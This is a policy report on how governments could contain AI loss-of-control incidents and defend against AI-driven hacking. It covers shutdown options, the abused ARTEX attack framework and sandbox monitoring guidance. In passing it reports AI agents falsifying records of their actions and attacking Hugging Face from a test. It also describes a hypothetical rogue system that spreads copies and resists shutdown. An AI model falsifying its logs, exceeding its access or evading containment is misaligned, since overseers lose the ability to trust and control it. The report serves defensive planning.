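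The remaining approach is to disconnect the internet's physical equipment. There are more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but data could still travel by satellite and over private connections. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in the time available. He also doubts that losing the usual routing and naming services would stop a very capable system. At best, a shutdown would contain the system, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

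**AI tools.** Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread across computers and use up the resources the rogue system needed, and a "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete it. These would do less damage than the other options, and he thinks they are more likely to work. However, neither exists, and the restraints needed to keep such a tool under human control might stop it from defeating the rogue system. The government might also lose control of the tool and have two uncontrolled systems to deal with. A hunter/killer AI could have more computing power than its target, because it could use entire data centres while the rogue system might have to steal whatever it could find.

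Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention and planning with other countries more important. He calls his analysis preliminary, and it deliberately excludes local measures and cooperation between countries that starts only after the crisis begins. It is therefore good evidence against relying on a dramatic last resort, but not evidence that containment always fails.

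### Choosing how far to go

Officials also need a rule for deciding when to escalate. Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a loss of control incident. They recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also warn that ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware scanners, are essential but may not be enough.

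In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University proposes three classes of containment, numbered from 0 to 2:

- **Class 0** covers local measures that affect no more than one data centre, such as isolating a system or using an automatic kill switch.
- **Class 1** covers significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down groups of data centres or parts of a network.
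- **Class 2** covers widespread emergency shutdowns, including electricity and factories, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

He suggests using a class of measures once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measures themselves would cause. When an AI system is deliberately resisting control, officials would escalate one step at a time and keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was over. For accidental incidents, he favours automatic circuit breakers that can be reset quickly and that leave the system disconnected if they fail.

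The rule about damage is a useful starting point, but it could mislead officials because a shutdown cannot undo past damage. They should compare the cost of a shutdown with the further damage it would probably prevent. Suppose a regional network shutdown would cost $10 billion and has a 50% chance of stopping an incident. If the incident has already done $12 billion in damage but would do only $4 billion more, the shutdown would prevent an expected loss of $2 billion and is not worth it. If the incident has done only $1 billion in damage but would do another $100 billion, the shutdown would prevent an expected loss of $50 billion and is worth it.

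Gruetzemacher also separates containment from neutralisation, which means removing the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. If officials restore a network while copies of the system remain on it, the incident may start again. He suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" for checks, and thinks Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would be more useful at this stage than during initial containment. The surest method would be to replace the affected equipment or leave it disconnected for good, which would be extremely expensive. A government should therefore include the time neutralisation takes when it estimates the cost of a shutdown.

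The framework has important gaps, most of which Gruetzemacher acknowledges. It barely covers international coordination, and it leaves out how officials would detect an incident and confirm what kind it was. Officials could not choose between a circuit breaker and gradual escalation without knowing whether the AI system was resisting them, and automatic shutdowns may have to happen before anyone has time to check.

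American agencies have held few public exercises on containing an AI system. In June 2024, CISA brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft building in Virginia for its first exercise on AI incidents. SecurityWeek reports that the exercise covered incidents that endangered an AI system or its information. That helps agencies prepare for an attack on a company's AI, but to prepare for containment they need to practise stopping an AI system that is itself causing harm.

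### How far each measure could reach

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed three degrees of loss of control: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. An operator can handle almost any deviation by shutting the system down, as long as the operator notices it. Shutdown could also end a bounded loss of control if the model were still running only on the operator's computers, even if its agents had broken into systems elsewhere. A provider can do about as much by disconnecting a stolen model, or one that a customer is misusing, if all the copies are on accounts that somebody can identify.

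Seizure and remote removal could work in the less severe cases of bounded loss of control, where there are at most a few hundred copies or a central point that the FBI can take over. A security agency adds the most in these cases, because companies generally cannot lawfully enter other people's computers. With faster warrants and tools it had already tested, the FBI might handle thousands of copies. It is unlikely to succeed against a system whose copies double in number every two days.

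Emergency powers over communications make sense only for a severe bounded loss of control. The American economy produces roughly $80 billion of goods and services a day, so a shutdown that stopped even 2% of one day's output would cost more than the $1.4 billion threshold that appears to separate deviation from bounded loss of control. The government would cause one national-level event to stop another. This might still be right, but the shutdown would slow the system without removing it.

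Vermeer's global measures are meant for a bounded loss of control that is about to become strict. By his assessment, they would probably fail, and the electromagnetic pulses could cause a nuclear war. No measure on the ladder can reverse a strict loss of control, which is by definition as permanent as possible.

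## Defending networks and infrastructure, and the staff to do it

Network defence depends less than any other function on who or what is attacking. An investigator needs a suspect and a prosecutor must prove a guilty mind, but fixing a security flaw stops anyone from exploiting it. Repairing the flaw in Australia's Medicare portal beforehand would have kept out OpenAI's agent, as well as any criminal or foreign spy who tried to use it.

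The main measures are ordinary ones. Patching means installing the vendor's repair for a known flaw. Strong authentication requires more than a password, such as a physical key that won't work on a fake website. Separating networks stops an intruder who has taken over an office computer from reaching the pumps or the payroll. Patching can't fix a flaw the vendor doesn't know about, but the other two measures may still stop an intruder who exploits one. None of this helps against threats that don't come over a network, such as biological weapons.

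### Attack tools that run on language models

An agentic offensive framework is a program that directs AI agents through the stages of a hack. CISA's 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reported that the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these tools. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk points out that CISA did not give the number of incidents or identify the federal agencies, so it is hard to tell how big the problem is.

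The FBI had already warned about one such tool, ARTEX, on 13 November. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July, supposedly for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to find weaknesses by attacking its systems. Hackers were using it by August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), some took under three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as an administrator's powers. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another attack affected customers of a ConnectWise backup service. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it gave access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins.

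ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user has to connect one. It works with Claude and GPT, but the FBI found that hackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These were cheap, and there were no noticeable refusals when hackers presented their requests as penetration testing. Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies still circulate, and in early November researchers found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. Stricter rules for American developers would have done little to stop this, so potential victims have to protect themselves.

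On 30 November the FBI also launched Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help them do so. All 55 FBI field offices are taking part, and the help is open to large companies, local businesses, police departments and county governments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026). The FBI advises organisations to do the following:

- decide in advance who can act in an emergency;
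- find out what each stolen password or access key would open, and how to disable it;
- check software updates before installing them;
- limit what their own AI tools can do, and require human approval for important decisions;
- confirm the identity of job applicants, employees and vendors;
- plan how to keep essential services running during an attack.

### The same methods, used faster

CISA says these frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change hackers' methods or the flaws they exploit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre titled its own alert "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster". CISA's advice is therefore also familiar. It tells organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, patch the most dangerous flaws first, use strong authentication, give each account as few permissions as possible, separate their networks, and keep logs on a separate,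 protected system. Protecting logs this way is especially useful against AI agents, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of what they had done.

Greater speed and scale can still make a large difference. Suppose a company has 200 systems on the internet, four of which have serious flaws. A human hacker who has time to test ten at random has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the flawed systems. A tool that tests all 200 will find all four. The tool is no more skilled than the human, but the company can no longer rely on its old supplier portal going unnoticed. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at exploiting overlooked systems. ARTEX also generates a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, so the victim may well get an alert but not have time to respond.

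CISA's claim might not hold for frameworks that use stronger models. Anthropic's Mythos has found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and defenders can't patch such flaws until someone writes the patches. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in May that the agency's traditional ways of handling flaws would not keep up with the number that AI would uncover, according to Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* (2026). He was particularly worried about open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

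The same models can help defenders. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, described a demonstration in which Mythos found a flaw in a bank's system, emptied accounts, and then fixed the flaw. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that the government's Gold Eagle programme coordinates the search for flaws in critical infrastructure and helps private companies get access to advanced models. But Garbarino also warned, in a committee release carried by EIN Presswire, that some water and power systems may have flaws nobody can fix, because they were never meant to be digital. Separating those systems from other networks is probably the best protection available.

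### Patching in a hurry

A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals where the flaw was, and AI makes this comparison faster. In June 2026 CISA responded with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal civilian agencies to rank patches by risk. Andersen explained in Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) that the previous approach was to apply every patch as quickly as possible. Agencies now have three days to fix some particularly dangerous flaws.

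A week of outages in November grounded flights and disrupted banking and email across the country. Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026) reports that Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said many of the outages appeared to come from companies and agencies hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found. Officials had shared no evidence of a cyberattack. The flights were grounded for a different reason, which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said was a badly configured router. Ranking patches by risk is sensible when staff are rushed, because they can then test the less urgent ones properly before installing them.

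### A smaller CISA

CISA is taking on this work with about a third fewer people than it had at the end of 2024.

| Date | CISA employees |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 3,300 |
| May 2025 | 2,540 |
| December 2025 | 2,389 |
| November 2026 | About 2,200 |

The first three figures come from MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*. The last figure is Walkinshaw's and is less certain. When he asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin for the current number at a hearing that month, Mullin could not give one. In June, Mullin had said CISA needed 2,800 people.

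CISA's budget has fallen less than its workforce. Congress gave the agency about $2.9 billion for the 2024 fiscal year and about $2.6 billion for 2026. For 2027, the White House proposed cutting roughly $700 million and 900 jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* (2026). Senate appropriators want to give it about $2.68 billion, with more than $60 million for hiring and at least $5 million for testing civilian agencies' defences with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

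Some of the people who left are hard to replace. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the cuts reached CISA's red teams, who attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses before hackers do. David Stern, the driving force behind the agency's programme for warning organisations about ransomware, has also left. During the Homeland Security shutdown in early 2026, only about 40% of the staff could work, and six technical experts from teams such as threat hunting resigned in one day. Andersen told Congress that CISA's capacity for critical work was becoming "exceedingly strained".

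The administration argues that the cuts removed waste and returned CISA to its core mission of protecting federal networks and infrastructure. Mullin insists that the agency has "not missed a mission". Headcount is a crude measure of defence, and a smaller agency can do better work if it drops the right things. But CISA's losses included red teams and threat hunters, who are part of its core mission. Little is known about how the cuts have affected CISA's services, so five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office in August to examine the effects.

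The administration is now trying to rebuild what it cut. The White House announced on 25 November that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles, expected to add more than 400 in the coming months, and had been exempted from the usual hiring limits. If Walkinshaw's 2,200 includes the new arrivals, another 400 would bring CISA to about 2,600, still 200 short of Mullin's target. Security checks slow hiring, and about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). Mullin expected rebuilding to take at least a year from the Senate's confirmation of a permanent director.

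The FBI's capacity is harder to judge, because it does not appear to publish a current count of its cyber staff. Nearly a quarter of all FBI agents were working on immigration enforcement, according to figures Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025. That number is a year old and covers the whole bureau, so it gives only a rough idea of what cyber investigations lost. CISA also reportedly moved some staff to immigration work. Neither agency appears to disclose how many AI specialists it employs.

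### A strategy and three bills

CISA's new strategy, CISA 2030, requires more from this workforce. Its three pillars are leading national cyber defence, hardening infrastructure, and helping the country keep essential services going in an emergency. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that CISA wants to find and remove hackers' footholds in critical infrastructure before anyone uses them. This would be valuable against a patient state such as China, but the work requires the kind of threat hunters who have been resigning.

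The milestones so far are administrative. CISA is to start reviewing its services within 60 days of the strategy's release, present a plan for carrying out the strategy and tracking its results within 180 days, and publish a progress report within a year. Outsiders may therefore have to wait a year to find out whether the strategy has made any infrastructure safer.

House Republicans introduced three bills in November that would add to CISA's duties or its expertise, alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes them:

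- **The AI INSIGHT Act**, from Representative Matt Van Epps, would have CISA help federal civilian agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit each agent's access, monitor it, and shut it off if necessary.
- **The SECURE IT Act**, from Representative Andy Ogles, would put into law Homeland Security's existing responsibility for the information technology industry, which CISA would carry out.
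- **The BRIDGE AI Act**, from Representative Vince Fong, would create a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from national laboratories, research centres, universities and companies.

The AI INSIGHT Act is the most relevant to unauthorised actions because it concerns agents the government operates. BRIDGE AI might help CISA more in the short run, since the agency could borrow experts who would never apply for a permanent government job. None of the three bills appears to have advanced beyond introduction, and they face the same January deadline as the ROOT CAUSE Act. Democrats will control the next House. Moira Bergin, who directs the Democratic staff of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, said members would try to reverse cuts and speed up cyber hiring, according to MeriTalk.

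### Can anyone defend at machine speed?

Garbarino says that defenders cannot keep working "at human speed" while attackers work at the speed of computers. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. No government official can learn of an attack, understand it and approve a response that quickly, but much of the response does not need an official, and some of it can be automated.

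| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Combining logs and sorting alerts | Software | A mistake wastes an analyst's time |
| Suspending one employee's account | Software, with a person reviewing it afterwards | Staff can restore the account in minutes |
| Installing a patch on a critical system | Software, after a person approves the tests | A bad patch can cause an outage |
| Disconnecting a hospital's records or part of a power grid | A person with authority | A mistake can endanger lives |

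An example with invented figures shows why this division of work makes sense. Suppose 2% of automated alarms are real attacks. Suspending an account costs $100 in lost work and prevents $50,000 of damage if the attack is real. The expected saving is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000, so the software should act immediately. Disconnecting a hospital's records costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of damage if the attack is real. The expected saving is only $200,000, so the software should leave the records connected and call someone. Disconnection becomes worthwhile once the chance of a real attack is above 10%, and the person's first job is to find out whether the chance is that high.

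That person also has to act quickly. If it takes four hours to reach the hospital's chief executive, a three-hour attack will already be over. CISA and the FBI both recommend settling this beforehand. CISA wants organisations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". A night-shift engineer could then, for example, cut the link between the office network and the power controls without waking anyone for approval. CISA also runs CI Fortify, a programme that helps infrastructure operators isolate their systems during an attack and recover them.

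The objection about speed therefore applies to network owners rather than the agencies. In the first three hours, the owner has to do nearly everything, because the agencies are not on the network and may not know about the attack. The agencies are most useful before an attack, when they can find weaknesses and run exercises, and after it, when they can warn the next target. The FBI hopes to speed up its work after attacks, and its cyber strategy, which CyberScoop quotes, calls for AI tools to analyse malware, support attribution and decide which victims to notify first. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos welcomed the November warnings but thought they came late. If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, he wants the fourth to hear in time to act.

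### Advice that most owners can ignore

CISA's directives serve only as signals to the private companies that own most infrastructure, according to FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025). Other regulators set binding security rules for some industries, including electricity and pipelines, but water is a notable gap. The Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but withdrew the instruction within months, after several states and industry groups sued.

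Voluntary advice can still put some pressure on organisations to act. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, approves of the government acting like a weather station that issues warnings. He adds that some organisations may dislike the warnings because they may later have to answer for how they responded. A company that ignored CISA's alert and then lost its customers' data could struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

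This kind of pressure does little for an organisation that can't afford to follow the advice. Thomas gives the example of a small water utility that receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what it can disconnect without cutting off the water. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes about five full-time employees, which may be more than the utility's whole technical staff. Thomas and Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens want the federal government to help pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators could share. The country has about 50,000 community water systems, or 23 for every CISA employee, so shared monitoring would probably help more of them than individual visits from CISA's advisers.

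## Protecting developers and restricting access to models

CISA's advice to water utilities applies to AI developers too, but a developer can lose more in a single break-in. A company can change leaked passwords, but it can't disable a stolen copy of a model's weights, because the thief can run the copy without contacting the developer. The thief can also retrain the model fairly cheaply to stop refusing dangerous requests. The cost of running a very large model rules out some thieves but not a foreign government. After a theft, the developer can only wait for newer models to make the stolen one less valuable.

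Some of a developer's secrets are much easier to steal than a model. The weights of a leading model are so large that a thief has to move a great deal of data, and a company can limit what leaves its network and watch for unusual transfers. But a thief can carry out a research idea on a phone. Prosecutors at the US Department of Justice (2026) allege that a couple in Silicon Valley spent months photographing hundreds of computer screens showing confidential information from Google and another company. On the night before they travelled to Iran in December 2023, one of them allegedly took about 24 photographs of the other's work screen. Software that looks for copied files would probably have missed these photographs.

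### What counterintelligence offers a developer

Counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping spies, can include warning a developer that foreign services are targeting it, vetting people in sensitive jobs, investigating a suspected insider and, if necessary, making an arrest. Trump asked for more of this in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. In it, he tells the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*.

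The warnings may be the most valuable part, because a developer sees only the attacks on itself. The FBI might know from another victim or an informant that a foreign service is posing as a recruitment agency to approach AI researchers. But if the warning is classified, the company's security chief may be unable to tell colleagues why they should be careful.

Vetting is harder to provide. The government can check people against secret records that employers can't see, but it normally does so only for jobs that need a security clearance, which most jobs at a developer don't. American law also generally forbids employers from rejecting permanent residents because they aren't citizens. Many leading AI researchers were born abroad, and a developer that treated them all as suspects would lose people it needs.

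### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over a recording device hidden in the company's offices. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations, which have not yet gone to trial. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It had been there for about two days, and its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with the government. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who joined OpenAI in July 2025, was not authorized to attend those meetings, but security cameras showed him near the room on several dates.

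CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* gives more details from the complaint. Someone had used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask how to build and hide a recorder. Alfozan allegedly entered the room on 5 October and looked behind the television. Security staff found a similar device the same day in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

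OpenAI did much of the early investigation. Its security team found the device and used AI to identify a suspect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). But a company can't search an employee's home or stop him from leaving the country. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, investigators who searched Alfozan's home and phone found similar electronic parts, along with photographs on the phone of another recording device and of televisions in other OpenAI rooms.

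On 19 October a judge refused him bail, although the Saudi consulate had offered to pay it and not to issue him travel documents. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors cited Ali Alzabarah, a former Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, who left the United States before being charged.

The public evidence of foreign spying is limited. Alfozan faces a single charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and the complaint does not allege espionage. Prosecutors later said that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI project, but they left open whether he wanted to help himself, a foreign government or both. His lawyer denies any foreign plot and told The National that the allegations seemed "wholly out of character" (*Prosecutors call Saudi suspect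 and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'*, 2026). OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

Vetting might not have helped, since Alfozan had lived in the United States for years and held a green card since 2020. The case is good evidence that the FBI can act quickly once a company has identified a suspect, but weaker evidence that it could have found Alfozan on its own.

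### Securing developers' test environments

An AI agent could also take a model out of the building, if it had access to the weights and a way to send them to an outside server. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA tries to prevent this. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test models. Besides its advice on shutting agents down and restarting them, it asks developers to do the following:

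- give each agent only the access its task requires, and let it reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway the company monitors;
- restrict any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unobserved;
- monitor the model, its harness, the computer and the network, and keep agents away from the logs;
- plant "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent has gone out of bounds;
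- have people as well as AI systems test the controls before using them.

Several of these measures would also obstruct a human thief, because a spy who has taken over an engineer's account has to get the weights out through the same network an AI agent would use.

The network rule addresses a mistake developers have already made. Parnes describes how a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Restricting the machines to a short list of approved addresses would probably have kept the models away from real companies.

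Following the advice on monitoring would require a bigger change. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their agents because there is too much data for people to read. The guidance warns against relying on AI alone. People can still investigate the most important alarms, and ordinary software can block a forbidden connection without judging what the agent intended.

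The guidance is voluntary, and no developer appears to have announced adopting all of it, though some may already follow much of it. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the government applied security law to the models themselves. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had just released. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) confirms that one directive covered both models. Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, presumably because it had no reliable way to check their nationality. The department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated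 export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

The government did not publish the order or explain it. Anthropic said the concern was jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards, but called the flaws minor and common to other models. According to RANE (2026), the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak of Mythos 5, which made the White House worry about China's access to the model.

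The legal basis for the export controls was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but never one that kept a product from every foreigner. The letter that lifted the controls supports this explanation. As Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes it, a licence was "no longer required" to export the models or for a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

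Export law is an awkward fit for this purpose. The reported danger was a jailbreak of a model known for its hacking ability, which is quite different from weapons of mass destruction. Claude's customers also never receive the model's weights, and the Commerce Department has previously advised that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not in itself an export of the software. If Anthropic had not obeyed the order, a court might have had to decide whether it was lawful. The company had good reason to obey, because wilful violations of the act carry up to 20 years in prison, and the act exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of government agencies.

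Anthropic negotiated an end to the export controls on its models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. Even after the controls ended, Mythos 5 was available only to customers the government had approved, FedScoop reports, while another Anthropic model built on the same technology was on sale worldwide.

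### How far export controls reach

The episode shows that officials can sometimes halt access to a model within a day, without an AI-specific law. The Commerce Department holds this power, not the FBI or Homeland Security. Trump's executive order on AI and security, issued ten days earlier, had stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing of AI models, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains. The export order used a different law to impose something close to a licence.

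Because the order was secret, other developers could not learn exactly what had alarmed the government or whether their own models had the same fault. Just Security notes speculation that officials were singling out Anthropic, which the defence department had named a supply chain risk in February. It also suggests that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may only be able to issue one-off private orders. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

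The table shows which uses of a model a similar order could probably stop.

| Who is using the model | Could an export order stop it? |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers, on the developer's servers | Yes, as in June |
| The developer's foreign employees | Yes, as in June |
| The developer's American employees and the agents they run | Probably not |
| A thief with a stolen copy | No, because the thief is already breaking the law |
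| Anyone who has downloaded public weights | No |

The third row matters most for unauthorised actions by AI agents. RANE reports that the June order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company's American employees could presumably have continued training and testing both models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test, and a similar order would have excluded some of the staff without stopping the agents.

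Weights that are already public are even harder to control, since American export rules generally exempt software that anyone can freely obtain. Controls also come too late once software has spread. The encryption program PGP appeared on the internet in 1991 and was soon in use abroad, although the United States then treated strong encryption as a weapon. Investigators pursued its author, Phil Zimmermann, for about three years before dropping the case, but nobody could have recalled the program whatever the outcome. The June order worked because Anthropic still controlled the weights, and it would have had no effect on the Chinese open-weight models that hackers chose for ARTEX.

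### Does guarding a lead speed up the race?

Critics who fear an AI arms race can object to all these protections. A rival that can't steal or buy American models may spend more on building its own, and a developer that feels secure in its lead may use the time to build something more dangerous. Supporters reply that a developer can use its lead to make models safer only if rivals can't steal them. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to pause for six months to improve a model's safeguards. If its secrets are safe, it will still be three months ahead when it finishes. If the rival steals the model in the first month, the lead disappears and the rival can run the model without the improved safeguards. The developer then has little reason to continue the pause.

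Supporters have the better argument about theft. Without good security, a company's caution may be pointless, though security doesn't guarantee that the company will use its lead to be careful. Their argument for export controls is weaker. Foreign customers who lost access to Claude for 18 days had a new reason to choose a Chinese model that Washington couldn't switch off, which helps the rivals the controls are meant to hold back.

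How officials talk about protection also matters. After Alfozan's arrest, Jay Clayton said the case showed why "winning the global super intelligence race" was a national security matter, although the complaint did not allege spying for anyone. The FBI could have made the same arrest without officials talking about a race. China might well feel threatened by an American promise to win, though it would have no good reason to feel that way about better security at OpenAI.

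## Who should lead, and what holds the agencies in check

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the American response to AI incidents. His office makes him well placed to hear about foreign threats, but he cannot give orders to developers. His Super Intelligence Force is also responsible for keeping American AI ahead, and he has cited Alfozan's arrest as a reason to win the AI race. China and Britain have divided the work differently.

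A lead body receives the first report of an incident, decides which agencies to call and settles disagreements between them. It doesn't need every power itself if it can get other bodies to use theirs.

### Five possible leads

The table gives a rough judgement of five kinds of body as they usually work in the United States.

| Lead | Expertise | Powers | Speed | Openness | Independence from promoting the industry |
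|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence chief | Foreign threats | Coordinates agencies but can't order companies to act | Fast, with direct access to the president | Low | Low at present, because of the Force's second job |
| Law enforcement agency | Crime and evidence | Searches, seizures and arrests | Fast once it suspects a crime | Low during an investigation | Fairly high |
| Emergency-management body | Logistics and public safety | Money, supplies and coordination | Fast once harm has begun | High | High |
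| Civilian technical regulator | AI models, if it can hire the staff | Whatever Congress grants | Slow to write rules, fast to issue orders | Fairly high | Depends on its parent department |
| Independent investigations board | Causes of accidents | Subpoenas at most | Months or years | High | High |

An intelligence chief can see secret information from many agencies, which would help when it is unclear whether a foreign state was behind an attack. Clayton also has unusual experience of policing companies. Financial Express notes that he is not an AI researcher, but he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, when it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions, and later served as a US attorney in New York. A successor with a career in espionage might know much less about companies.

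The drawbacks come from the office itself. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it denied the agency police and subpoena powers, partly because it feared creating a secret police. Developers and the public may also be uneasy about having an intelligence official as their main contact on AI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and the Pentagon's Emil Michael frame model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy. He thinks this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

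The FBI is the natural lead when a person has misused or stolen a model. The Justice Department built its AI task force for such cases, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche describing the task force as a way to work with Clayton. The FBI is a less natural lead when an AI agent takes an unauthorised action, because the developer would have to report itself to law enforcement.

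The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would be poorly suited to stopping an AI agent, but well suited to getting drinking water to a city after an agent had shut down the pumps. An investigations board could explain why the agent did it, but would be too slow to run the emergency response. Crash investigations often take a year or more. The board should also stay separate from the lead agency, because it may have to judge that agency's decisions.

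A technical regulator could combine knowledge of AI with the power to halt dangerous work, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can do at a reactor. The United States has no such body for AI. CAISI can test models only when their developers agree, and its leadership has been unstable. The Associated Press reports that officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months.

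Whoever leads should not also have to help the industry grow. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission both jobs for nuclear power, then abolished it in 1974 and handed safety to a separate regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed that duty after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. Clayton has the same two jobs for AI. He told a television programme, as MeriTalk reported, that the government should be well informed while "not holding people back". Those aims would conflict if an incident called for restrictions.

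### China's emergency plan

China treats an AI emergency as one more kind of disaster. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" in all these areas. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases, in which officials prepare, watch for signs of trouble, respond, and rebuild. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

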